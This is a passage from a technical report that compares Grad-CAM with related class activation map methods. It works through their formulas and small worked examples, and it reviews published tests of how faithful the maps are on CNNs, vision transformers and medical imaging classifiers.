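### Methods that keep only positive gradients

Several later methods avoid sign cancellation by removing negative derivatives before they can cancel anything. The best known is Grad-CAM++. Its channel weight is

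w_k = Σ_ij a_ij ReLU(D^k_ij)

where D^k_ij is the derivative of the logit at that cell. The coefficient a_ij is meant to measure the cell's importance. In the usual implementation, wherever the derivative is not zero,

a_ij = 1 / (2 + S_k D^k_ij)

where S_k is the sum of the activations in map k.

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, argue that these coefficients have little effect. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, they found that S_k D^k_ij mostly lay between −0.2 and 0.15 for a sample image, so the coefficients lay between about 0.48 and 0.53. The pattern held over 10,000 images. If every coefficient is close to ½, the channel weight is close to half the sum of the positive derivatives. Normalising removes the factor of ½, which leaves Grad-CAM with each negative derivative replaced by zero. Lerma and Lucas call this Grad-CAM+.

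They also found errors in the derivation of the coefficients. The derivation requires the weighted feature maps to add up to the class score, which gives one equation per class for a much larger number of unknown coefficients, so there are infinitely many solutions. It appears to find a single solution because it differentiates the equation as if the coefficients were constants, although they depend on the activations. It also assumes that the class score is the exponential of the logit, but the exponential of twice the logit would be equally legitimate and would give different coefficients. A few coefficients become enormous because the denominator can come close to zero. Over the 10,000 images, the coefficients ranged from about −1.4 million to about 560,000.

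Lerma and Lucas dimmed each image according to its heatmap and recorded the probability that VGG-16 still gave the correct class. They used the 4,219 images for which this probability was originally above 0.5. With maps computed from logits, the probability under Grad-CAM++ was on average 1.24 times that under Grad-CAM and 1.06 times that under Grad-CAM+. With maps computed from probabilities, the ratios were 1.27 and 1.01. So most of Grad-CAM++'s advantage over Grad-CAM comes from dropping the negative derivatives, which Grad-CAM+ also does. Calling Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM+ "equivalent" is a little strong for the logit version, because the ratio between them typically varied by a factor of about 1.5 from image to image.

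Lerma and Lucas mention that some software computes Grad-CAM+ under the name "Grad-CAM", and that some uses probabilities instead of logits. A published "Grad-CAM" heatmap may therefore not follow the original formula.

LayerCAM and element-wise Grad-CAM keep a separate derivative for each cell. Using the formulas that Cai gives, and omitting an outer ReLU, they are

LayerCAM: Σ_k ReLU(D^k_ij) A^k_ij

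Element-wise Grad-CAM: Σ_k ReLU(D^k_ij A^k_ij)

LayerCAM and element-wise Grad-CAM are identical when activations cannot be negative. They can differ otherwise. For an activation of −2 and a derivative of −0.5, LayerCAM gives 0 and element-wise Grad-CAM gives 1.

In the 2 × 2 example, Grad-CAM++ uses only the derivative of 2 at top left. Its coefficient is 1/(2 + 12 × 2) = 1/26, so the channel weight is 2/26, or about 0.077. LayerCAM multiplies each positive derivative by the activation in its own cell. After normalising, the maps are:

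| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM's counterfactual map | 1 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| LayerCAM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM++ highlights the supporting cell that Grad-CAM misses, but it also highlights the cell that counts against the class. Its heatmap is the same as Grad-CAM's counterfactual map, which is meant to show evidence against the class. LayerCAM highlights only the cell that supports the class.

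LayerCAM's success here depends on there being only one channel. Suppose two channels are active in a cell, contributing 5 and −6. The cell lowers the logit by 1, but LayerCAM gives it a value of 5. This error grows with the number of channels. If 100 channels have an activation of 1 in a cell on an object, half with a derivative of 0.1 and half with −0.1, their contributions cancel, but LayerCAM still gives the cell a value of 5. A background cell where no channel is active gets 0. For almost any class, some of the channels that respond to the object will have positive derivatives, so the object will look bright in that class's map.

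Cai observed this behaviour in an image of a tiger cat and a boxer. Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and element-wise Grad-CAM all highlighted the animals when used to explain "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid that ResNet-18 ranked as the least likely class. Grad-CAM highlighted essentially nothing. Cai concludes that methods with an early ReLU locate foreground objects well but do not explain the prediction. One image is weak evidence, but the result is what we would expect from the formulas.

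Two variations that Selvaraju and colleagues tried also show that a method can localise better by ignoring the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. Replacing each derivative with its absolute value, which discards the sign, reduced the localisation error from 59.65% to 58.19%. Using guided backpropagation, which blocks negative gradients at every ReLU on the way back, reduced it to 59.14% but made the maps less specific to the class. As the researchers acknowledge, the test cannot fully measure this loss of specificity, because most ImageNet images contain only one class.

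### From logits to probabilities

The remaining problem would exist even if every cell of the map were exact. A softmax turns differences between logits into probabilities, so adding 10 to every logit changes none of them. With two classes,

p_1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(y_1 − y_2))

A map of one logit shows what raised that logit, including evidence that raised a rival class's logit just as much. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) describes Grad-CAM as answering "Why P?", where P is the predicted class. Users often want to know why the network chose P over another class.

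One remedy is to backpropagate from the probability. Cai's Theorem 3 shows what this does to the map. Let E_k be Grad-CAM's map for the logit of class k, before the ReLU, and let c be the class being explained. Differentiating the softmax gives

∂p_c/∂y_c = p_c(1 − p_c)

∂p_c/∂y_k = −p_c p_k for every other class k

By the chain rule, the derivative of the probability with respect to an activation A is

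∂p_c/∂A = p_c(1 − p_c) ∂y_c/∂A − p_c Σ_{k≠c} p_k ∂y_k/∂A

Since the probabilities add up to 1, we can replace 1 − p_c with the sum of the other probabilities and combine the terms:

∂p_c/∂A = p_c Σ_{k≠c} p_k (∂y_c/∂A − ∂y_k/∂A)

Cai's intermediate steps have the two derivatives in the brackets the wrong way round, but the final result has the correct sign. Averaging over cells and multiplying by the activations are both linear operations, so they carry the same combination over to the maps:

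E_c^prob = p_c Σ_k p_k (E_c − E_k)

The sum can include class c, because the term for c is zero. The formula also holds for HiResCAM, but not for methods that apply a ReLU to the individual derivatives.

Suppose that there are two classes and two regions, and that each class's map adds up to its logit.

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Rival | 6 | 1 | 7 |
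| Target minus rival | −1 | 3 | 2 |

The target's probability is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, and the rival's is 0.12. The target's logit map is brightest in region 1. The probability map is 0.88 × 0.12 times the difference between the target's and rival's logit maps before the ReLU. This gives about −0.10 in region 1 and 0.31 in region 2, so the ReLU sets region 1 to zero and keeps only region 2.

We can check both maps by removing each region in turn. Without region 1, the target's logit drops from 9 to 4 and the rival's from 7 to 1, so the target's probability rises to 0.95. Without region 2, the target's logit is 5 and the rival's is 6, so the target's probability falls to 0.27 and the prediction changes. The logit map correctly shows that region 1 contributed most to the target's logit, but this does not mean that region 1 is why the model chose the target over the rival. The counterfactual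 map does not help, because it is blank when both regions have positive values.

In Cai's example, an image of a tiger cat and a boxer, Grad-CAM's logit map for "tiger cat" on ResNet-18 also highlighted the boxer, while the probability map did not. The chosen layer fed directly into global average pooling, where Grad-CAM's terms are exact. The cells over the boxer therefore did raise the "tiger cat" logit, although Cai calls the logit map incorrect. Those cells presumably raised the "boxer" logit much more.

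The probability map has a weakness of its own. When p_c is close to 1, all the other probabilities are close to 0, and so is the whole map. In Cai's example, ResNet-18 gave "axolotl" a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, and the probability map failed to show the animal, although the logit map located it. The loss is a matter of numerical precision. We can rewrite the formula as

E_c^prob = p_c(1 − p_c)(E_c − Ē)

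where Ē is the average of the rivals' maps, weighted by each rival's share of the remaining probability. The network's confidence affects only the factor in front, which normalising would cancel if the computer could store the values accurately. But in single precision, a common number format for neural networks, a probability this close to 1 rounds to exactly 1, and the target's part of the map disappears.

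Cai's solution is to explain the same output as in ShapleyCAM, the logit plus the logarithm of the probability, which Cai names ReST (Residual Softmax Target-Class). Its map is

E_c^ReST = E_c + Σ_k p_k (E_c − E_k)

For a near-certain prediction, the second part vanishes and only the ordinary logit map remains. The combined map highlighted the animal in the axolotl image, and it highlighted the cat but not the boxer in the other image.

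That success will not always carry over. In the two-region example, the ReST map has values of 4.88 and 4.36, so region 1 is still the brightest. Region 2 would be brighter only if the rival's probability exceeded 0.25. In general, for each unit of the target's map, ReST subtracts (1 − p_c)/(2 − p_c) units of the rivals' average map, a fraction that is always below ½ and shrinks as the network becomes more confident. ReST avoids blank maps by dropping most of the contrast in the cases where the probability map would vanish.

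### Choosing the rival

Other methods contrast the target with rivals directly through their logits, which avoids the vanishing factor. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, backpropagate from

y_c − γ y_d

where d is a similar class and γ sets the strength of the comparison. Because differentiation is linear, the channel weights are simply α_k^c − γ α_k^d. At γ = 0 the method is Grad-CAM, and at γ = 1 it explains the full difference between the logits.

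Zhang and colleagues' motivating case is two blue birds, the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala, which differ mainly in wing colour. Grad-CAM's maps for both classes highlight the body and are nearly identical. Subtracting the Grandala's weights moves the highlight to the wings. The method needs no picture of a Grandala, since the classifier's weights already determine what raises that class's logit. By default, it sets γ to 0.6 and averages the results over the three most similar classes.

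Subtracting two finished heatmaps does not give the same result, and Zhang and colleagues found that direct subtraction produced noisy maps. In the two-region example, the normalised maps are 1 and 0.8 for the target, and 1 and 0.17 for the rival. Their difference is 0 and 0.63, which makes region 1 look neutral when it favours the rival. The ReLU causes a separate problem. If a cell contributes −1 to the target and −4 to the rival, both finished maps show 0, but the cell favours the target by 3. In a contrast map, such a cell can be bright even though it lowers the target's own logit, so the map has to be read differently from a single-class heatmap.

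To test the maps, Zhang and colleagues masked the brightest 5% of pixels and measured how much further the target's probability fell than that of the most similar class. On a set of bird images, this relative drop was 0.174 for Grad-CAM. For Finer-CAM it was 0.198 with the second-ranked class as the rival, 0.178 with the third and 0.174 with the fourth, so the benefit depends on the choice of rival. The measure also favours Finer-CAM, as Zhang and colleagues concede, because comparing with the second-ranked class directly optimises the relative drop. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) raises the same difficulty about an earlier contrast method, calling it obvious that maps computed from the target's probability will do better than maps computed from its logit when the score is itself a probability.

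Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, compare the target with all of its rivals at once. They subtract either the mean of the other logits, the largest of them, or a smooth compromise called log-sum-exp:

ln [ (1/(C − 1)) Σ_{k≠c} e^(y_k) ]

where C is the number of classes. The last version has a close connection to Cai's theorem. Subtracting this quantity from y_c gives ln(p_c/(1 − p_c)), the log-odds of the target, plus a constant. Its map is E_c − Ē, so after normalising it matches the probability map, but without the factor that vanishes.

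Piland and colleagues nevertheless recommend the mean, because it varies less from image to image and nearly reproduces Grad-CAM on ordinary networks. They compared normalised maps for 5,000 ImageNet images. On all four networks tested, the mean squared difference from Grad-CAM was below 0.001 for the version using the mean. On ResNet-50, it was 0.086 for the version using the largest rival and 0.066 for the one using log-sum-exp.

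The close match follows from standard training, in which the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits always add up to zero over the classes. A step of ordinary gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the final layer's weights over all classes unchanged, and weight decay shrinks it. If the maps of all classes add up to nearly zero, the mean of the rivals' maps is about −E_c/(C − 1), and subtracting it only rescales E_c. With 1,000 classes, the typical rival is also irrelevant, such as an airliner when the image shows a cat. The mean version is therefore no better than Grad-CAM for a user who wants to know why one bird species scored higher than another.

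It is most useful when someone has tampered with the network. Piland and colleagues fine-tuned networks to produce heatmaps that highlight the image's borders while still classifying correctly. This is possible because adding the same function of the activations to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but adds the same pattern to every class's Grad-CAM map. In the two-region example, adding 10 to both classes' values in region 1 changes the target's map to 15 and 4, while the difference between the classes stays at −1 and 3. Any method that subtracts rival maps with weights summing to 1 cancels the pattern. Finer-CAM at γ = 0.6 would keep 40% of it, and ReST would keep all of it.

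On ResNet-50, the mean squared difference between the maps before and after tampering was 0.232 for Grad-CAM and 0.057 for the mean version. The mean version also did much better than Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3, but slightly worse on ConvNeXt-Tiny, at 0.115 against 0.111. Fine-tuning may have changed what the networks rely on, in which case even a perfectly faithful map would differ somewhat. An attacker who knew about the method could also try to manipulate the differences between logits.

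*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tests more directly whether maps depend on the class. It measures the overlap between the brightest 5% of pixels in the map for the network's first choice and the brightest 5% in the map for its second. A method passes if the median overlap is significantly below 50%. Of the five established methods tested across four convolutional networks and two datasets, most failed. However, a large overlap does not prove that a map is unfaithful. Two breeds of dog may share most of the features that raise their logits, and accurate logit maps would then overlap too. The test does show that such maps are of little use for explaining why the network chose one class over the other.

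Their own method, CASE, uses a validation set to find the classes that the network most often confuses with the target. It averages the gradients of those classes' logits and removes from the target's gradient the part that points in the same direction:

g⊥ = g − (g·ḡ / ‖ḡ‖²) ḡ

where g is the target's gradient and ḡ is the average gradient of the confused classes. To first order, a change in the activations along g⊥ raises the target's logit without affecting the average logit of the confused classes. In effect, the method chooses a new γ for every image.

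If each region in the two-region example has a single activation of 1, the gradients equal the map values and we can compare the methods.

| Method | Units of rival map subtracted | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on the logit | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM on ReST | 0.11 per unit of target map | 4.88 | 4.36 |
| Finer-CAM, γ = 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| DiffGradCAM | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| CASE | 0.92 | −0.51 | 3.08 |

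CASE comes close to the true difference here, but it doesn't account for how strongly the evidence supports the rival. If the rival's values were 0.6 and 0.1 instead of 6 and 1, its gradient would point in the same direction, and CASE would produce the same map. Region 1 would add 5 to the target and only 0.6 to the rival, yet CASE would still leave it dark. The difference between the logits would correctly give 4.4 for region 1 and 3.9 for region 2.

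## Tests on networks whose used regions are known

So far, this report has shown Grad-CAM's errors with formulas and with examples small enough to check by hand. These errors are harder to measure in a trained network because nobody knows in advance which parts of an image it used. Researchers therefore test networks about which they know something for certain, for example that the weights are random or that part of the image cannot affect the output. A heatmap that contradicts such a fact is wrong, however plausible it looks.

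### Randomisation checks

The best-known early test checks only whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two versions. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, and the other trains the same network on shuffled labels. The tester then compares the new maps with the originals. Measures used for this include rank correlation and structural similarity, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). If the maps hardly change, they cannot explain what the network learned.

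Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map by one from guided backpropagation, failed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes Guided Grad-CAM as essentially an edge detector.

The same textbook treats the check as only a necessary condition. It is easy to meet, since even a method that turned the network's weights into random noise would pass. Grad-CAM passes almost automatically, because random weights in the final layer produce random channel weights, which mix the feature maps arbitrarily. The check therefore rules out methods that ignore the network, but not methods that use its weights in the wrong places.

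In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) randomised the final layer of two chest X-ray classifiers. The average rank correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps was 0.030 for a convolutional network and −0.125 for a vision transformer. Both passed the randomisation test easily, but the maps were almost useless for identifying the classifiers' mistakes.

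A map that depends on the weights can also mislead because someone chose the weights for that purpose. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) reports that Heo, Joo and Moon fine-tuned a network in 2019 with a loss function designed to make its Grad-CAM maps unreliable. Piland and colleagues' tampered networks, described in the previous section, follow the same idea.

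Such attacks can leave the map's arithmetic correct. Grad-CAM remains exact at the last layer of a ResNet whatever the weights are, but an attacker could train the earlier layers to move information away from the pixels it came from.

### A head that reveals the answer

Measuring Grad-CAM's error requires a map of each cell's true contribution. Draelos and Carin used variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer, and HiResCAM's map is exact on such networks. They measured the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between each method's map and the true contributions on the 1,449 validation photographs of PASCAL VOC 2012, which show 20 kinds of object.

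Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both on the ResNet variant. On both networks, the four largest distances were for aeroplanes, birds, cats and dogs. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class by definition, while Grad-CAM's distances were measured. These distances have no natural scale, and they don't measure how often a viewer would draw the wrong conclusion.

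Draelos and Carin give two examples where Grad-CAM would probably mislead a viewer. They applied Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to AxialNet, a classifier for chest CT scans, using 36,316 scans labelled for 83 abnormalities. In both examples the abnormality was in the lungs. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM map might have rejected the network for relying on irrelevant anatomy. The examples show that this error can happen, but not how common it is, because the researchers chose them.

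### Image grids with disconnected heads

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) designed a test in which some image regions could not affect the output being explained. They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, using only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. Each photograph passed through the convolutional layers separately and had its own classification head, which received no activations from the other three photographs. A map for the top left head should therefore be blank outside the top left quarter.

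The score is the share of the map's positive values that falls in the correct quarter. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one scores 0.25. Rao and colleagues made the test harder by putting two photographs of the same class in opposite corners. They computed 2,000 maps per method on VGG-11 and ResNet-18.

Grad-CAM highlighted both copies of the class, although only one could affect the logit. It applies each channel weight to the whole grid, so a channel that responds to dogs highlights both dogs. If both copies are equally active, Grad-CAM's score cannot exceed 0.5. Gradient × input and LayerCAM keep a separate derivative for each cell. Gradient × input scored almost perfectly, and LayerCAM did not highlight the copy that could not affect the logit.

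A high score shows only that a method assigns little weight outside the correct quarter. As Rao and colleagues acknowledge, the test cannot determine whether the values inside that quarter are right. The test also changes the network. An ordinary ResNet-18 pools over the whole feature map, so Grad-CAM is exact at its last layer. The modified version pools over one quarter at a time, which makes the gradients differ between cells, and Grad-CAM averages those differences away. Its failure on the modified ResNet-18 is therefore not evidence against Grad-CAM at the last layer of the ordinary network.

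When all four photographs could influence every logit, as in a normal network, Grad-CAM at the last layer located the correct quarter well. But heat in another quarter is not necessarily an error in that setting. In one grid with two breeds of dog, covering parts of the second dog changed the logit for the first, because the breeds share low-level features.

Rao and colleagues also questioned the usual way of comparing methods. Researchers normally compute Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and gradient × input at the pixels, so Grad-CAM explains only the head while gradient × input explains the whole network. When they computed all the methods at the last convolutional layer, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients located the correct quarter about as well as Grad-CAM.

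The extended study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), repeated the comparison across the layers of seven networks, including VGG-19 and ResNet-152. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients improved steadily towards the last layer, while Grad-CAM performed poorly except near it. The paper attributes this to the weak localisation of early features. Applying Grad-CAM to an earlier layer to get a finer grid will therefore often produce a less accurate map.

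Rao and colleagues blurred pixel-level Integrated Gradients maps of 448 × 448-pixel images with a kernel 257 pixels wide. On VGG-11, the blurred maps located the correct quarter better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. Some averaging evidently helps, which fits the argument that it suppresses noise. But it can be done across neighbouring pixels after the multiplication, which preserves more information about location than taking one average per feature map. Blurring did not help gradient × input on ResNet-18, which the researchers attribute to that network's normalisation layers.

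### A network that cannot see part of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a permanent blind spot into a single network. They started with a theorem about an untrained one. It has one convolutional layer with V filters, followed by a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the pooled maps are zero. All other weights are random, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². If V is greater than 20, the expected value of the Grad-CAM map at any cell is at least

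(V − 20)/√V × √(h′w′/(16π)) × τ²/(hw) × ‖m‖

The feature maps are h × w cells before pooling and h′ × w′ after. The patch of pixels under the filter at a given cell has L2 norm ‖m‖. The bound is positive for every patch that is not completely black, including patches in the half that the network cannot use.

The theorem is weaker evidence against Grad-CAM than it seems, because the positive expectation comes from the ReLU. In an untrained network, each channel weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so the expected value before the ReLU is zero. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which leaves a positive average. The theorem does show that Grad-CAM treats the seen and unseen halves alike, since identical patches in the two halves have the same bound. Taimeskhanov and colleagues justify studying untrained networks by citing work showing that, under certain conditions, networks stay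 close to their initial weights during training. They also tested whether the effect persists after training.

For this, they modified VGG-16 by removing the last max pooling step, so that 14 × 14 maps reach the first fully connected layer, and fixing that layer's weights for the bottom nine rows at zero. They traced the remaining five rows back through the convolutions and found that the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, cannot affect the output. The right ImageNet class was among the trained network's top five predictions for 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the zeroed weights. The researchers think accuracy fell so little because the objects in ImageNet photographs are usually centred.

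Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of 100 images, covering 100 classes of animal. Every image has one animal in the visible area and another of the same class in the unseen strip. STACK-MIX joins the top of one photograph to the bottom of another. STACK-GEN uses pictures generated by DALL·E 3 that show one animal on top of another. For each map, they divided the L2 norm of the part in the unseen strip by the L2 norm of the whole map. The table gives the average of this ratio, multiplied by 100.

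| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A uniform map would score √(54/224) × 100, or about 49. A map that scores 22.7 has about 5% of its sum of squares in the strip, so the score is not a percentage of the map's heat. Grad-CAM puts much less weight in the strip than a uniform map would, but the correct amount is zero. Scores varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 on STACK-MIX.

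Ablation-CAM uses no gradients and instead weights each feature map by how much the score drops when that map is removed. Its similar result suggests that the error comes from using one weight for a whole feature map, regardless of how that weight is computed.

The images were designed to provoke this error. In an ordinary photograph, the bottom strip often contains grass or floor, which would activate the animal channels less. A head that does not use nine of its fourteen rows is also an extreme case. But the measure is lenient in that it counts only the bottom 54 pixel rows, which cover about three and a half of the nine unused rows of cells.

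Grad-CAM's maps for this network would still pass a randomisation check, since new weights would produce new maps.

### From cells to pixels

HiResCAM gets a perfect score even though it can never highlight the pixels in rows 89 to 170, which can affect the prediction. Its map is zero in all nine ignored rows because the derivatives there are zero. After upsampling, the blank area covers pixel rows 89 to 224, or 61% of the image, but only 24% of the image cannot affect the prediction.

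The discrepancy arises because a cell's receptive field, the pixels that can affect it, is larger than the block the cell covers in the heatmap. A 3 × 3 filter takes in one neighbouring position on each side, so every convolutional layer widens the field, and after each pooling step, later layers widen it by more pixels. At VGG-16's last convolutional layer, the receptive field is 196 × 196 pixels, but upsampling displays each cell over a block of about 16 × 16. The fifth row of cells is centred between pixel rows 72 and 73, so its field extends 98 rows below that point, to row 170, where the blind strip begins.

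HiResCAM therefore correctly identifies the cells the head used, but its maps can still mislead readers about which pixels mattered. The guarantee Draelos and Carin proved covers only the step from the last convolutional layer to the logit, and the same limit applies to Grad-CAM on networks where it is exact. In the CT examples, HiResCAM's maps show that the head used cells over the lungs, but some of the information in those cells could have come from outside the lungs.

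This matters less if the pixels near the centre of a receptive field affect the cell much more than the others do, because the usual display is then a fair approximation. Rao and colleagues found hints of this on VGG-11, where the positive values in gradient × input maps gathered around the object after blurring. They suggest this could reflect an effective receptive field much smaller than the theoretical one. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not measure how strongly rows 89 to 170 influenced their network, so it is unclear how serious an omission HiResCAM's extra blank area is.

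Upsampling adds a smaller error, because interpolation spreads heat from a cell into the area of its neighbours. In the grid test, this slightly lowered the scores of even the methods with zero derivatives in the wrong quarters.

### A planted clue

The opposite design gives the network a region it is known to use. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier that learned to treat a 5 × 5 pixel white square in the corner of an image as a sign of an automobile. On images with the square, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside it 100% of the time, and that of a plain gradient map 96% of the time.

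On images without the square, Grad-CAM's peak still landed in that corner 92% of the time, against 56% for the gradient map. The textbook counts this in Grad-CAM's favour, because it reveals the network's reliance on the corner even when the square is missing. That may be right, but a map that always peaked in the corner would score 100% on both sets of images without explaining the network's output on either. Nobody knows what the network used when the square was absent. Covering the corner in those images and recording the change in the logit would help show whether the network relied on it.

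### Vision transformers

The link between cells and pixels is weaker still in a vision transformer, which represents each image patch by a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers let every token draw on every other, so a token's receptive field is the whole image after one layer. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) calls an explanation region-faithful if the evidence credited to a region is computed from that region alone. Standard vision transformers do not have this property. The paper proposes testing for it by encoding each region in isolation and measuring how much of the classifier's accuracy remains.

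Many vision transformers also have a natural version of Taimeskhanov and colleagues' blind spot. Their classification head takes only the class token as input, an extra token added to the patch tokens, so the patch tokens that leave the final block cannot affect the logit. Wall and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps throughout ViT-B/16, a standard model of this kind. The final layer's maps were nearly blank when the channel weights were averages over the patch tokens. A blank map is correct there, because the logit's derivatives with respect to those tokens are all zero.

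Another version in Wall and colleagues' taxonomy takes the channel weights from the class token's gradient and applies them to the patch tokens. This version can produce a detailed heatmap at the output of the final block, even though the head never uses the patch tokens there. The researchers count well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM maps for the same model and image, depending on the layer, the position within the layer and the weighting, so saying that someone "used Grad-CAM" on such a model doesn't identify the map.

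This ambiguity may explain part of the disagreement among recent tests. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applied Grad-CAM to the last encoder layer of a small vision transformer. The test removed patches in order of importance and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell; lower scores are better. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, no better than a random order at 0.480. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights across layers, scored 0.221. If that network's head uses only the class token and the map came from the last layer's output, we should expect a score close to random. The result would then reflect the choice of layer rather than Grad-CAM in general.

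Grad-CAM did much better in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), which ran a similar test on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. Grad-CAM scored 0.336, HiResCAM 0.417 and a random order 0.512. HiResCAM's guarantee does not cover this network, and averaging may have removed some noise from the gradients, which would be consistent with Cai's argument. But the test set had only 116 scans, and the classifier was right on 57% of them. Rankings in such tests also depend on how the tester removes the patches.

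The type of attention also matters. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the box around the object for 98% of images on ResNet-50, 93% on ViT-B/16 and 100% on a Swin transformer. On EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form that needs less computation, called linear attention, the figure was 55%, below the 61% for a random point.

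Nishankar and colleagues attribute the failure to linear attention giving every location a global receptive field. That cannot be the whole explanation, because ViT-B/16 also has global attention and Grad-CAM did well on it. A more specific clue is their finding that activity in the feature maps was spread much more evenly across EfficientViT's cells than across Swin's. A peak outside the box does not prove that the map is wrong about which cells the head used, because the network may have stored evidence about the object in cells far away from it.

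### Agreement with objects and experts

Most published tests compare heatmaps with objects because an object's location is easy to obtain. A common measure is intersection over union, which divides the area shared by the highlighted region and the object by the total area they cover together. Draelos and Carin's experiments are a good check on this measure because the researchers know which map is exact.

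Grad-CAM, the less accurate map, had the higher average overlap on the ResNet-34 variant, at 31.8% compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. On the DenseNet variant the gap was only half a percentage point, and HiResCAM had the higher overlap for nine of the 20 classes. Draelos and Carin chose the best threshold for each method and class, so a poor threshold does not explain the difference.

Human judges also preferred Grad-CAM's less accurate maps. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of ResNet maps without naming the methods, and five people answered three questions about each pair, for 3,750 judgements in total. The workers more often rated Grad-CAM's highlight as smoother or rounder for all 20 classes, as more focused on the named object for 18, and as bigger for 16. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM expands the highlighted area beyond what the network used and happens to cover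 more of the object.

They conclude that nobody should use overlap to judge whether an explanation is correct, because a network may rely on the background. They accept overlap as a test of the network when the map is known to be exact, and infer from their low overlap scores that their networks made some use of the background. This inference is weaker because, as they note, classifiers tend to rely on small distinctive parts, and a map that covers only a dog's face also overlaps poorly with the whole dog.

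Looser measures of agreement can make a method look almost perfect. In Nishankar and colleagues' photographs, the box around the object covered 59% of the image on average, so a heatmap's peak could often fall inside it by chance. When they instead measured the share of the map's total heat inside the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM's score on the Swin transformer fell from 1.00 to 0.51, compared with 0.18 for a random map. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, now equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

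Tests of agreement and faithfulness can also rank methods differently on the same images. *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) evaluated heatmaps for a network that outlines foot ulcers. Grad-CAM's maps matched the wounds better than attention rollout's, but rollout did better by a small, statistically significant margin when the researchers removed or restored the most highlighted pixels of 200 images.

Chapagai and colleagues compared maps with experts on a larger scale, using chest X-rays. They trained DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested both models on X-rays from that hospital, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. For 520 findings at the second American hospital, radiologists had marked the most representative point. Their points fell inside the reference outline 88.8% of the time. Grad-CAM's peak fell inside it 57.5% of the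 time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer.

DenseNet-121 ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, so averaging the gradient cannot explain its misses. Either the head relied mainly on cells away from the finding, or those cells held information from elsewhere in their receptive fields. The size of the target also matters. DenseNet-121's peak fell inside the box for 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the training hospital, but for only 5.3% of cases in Hanoi of pleural thickening, an abnormality of the lungs' thin lining.

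The researchers also tested whether a doctor could use a map to detect a wrong diagnosis. For each finding that a network reported, they measured how concentrated the map was on the chest region. They calculated the probability that a correct report had a higher concentration than a false one, where 0.5 is chance. For DenseNet-121, this was 0.484 at the training hospital and 0.618 in Hanoi. Using the network's confidence instead of the map's concentration gave higher probabilities, 0.646 and 0.685.

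Adding the map measure to a score based on confidence did not help. Chapagai and colleagues fitted the combination at the training hospital, where the addition changed the result by +0.002, compared with −0.023 in Hanoi. The result was worse in Hanoi because more concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi.

The chest region is a coarse target, so a map centred on the wrong lung would count as well placed. But the result would not be surprising even if the maps were exact, because most of DenseNet-121's mistakes came from misclassifying what was in the chest rather than from using regions outside it. About half or more of its reported findings were false, yet fewer than 3% of all its reported findings had maps less concentrated on the chest than a uniform map would be.

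## How other class activation map methods compare

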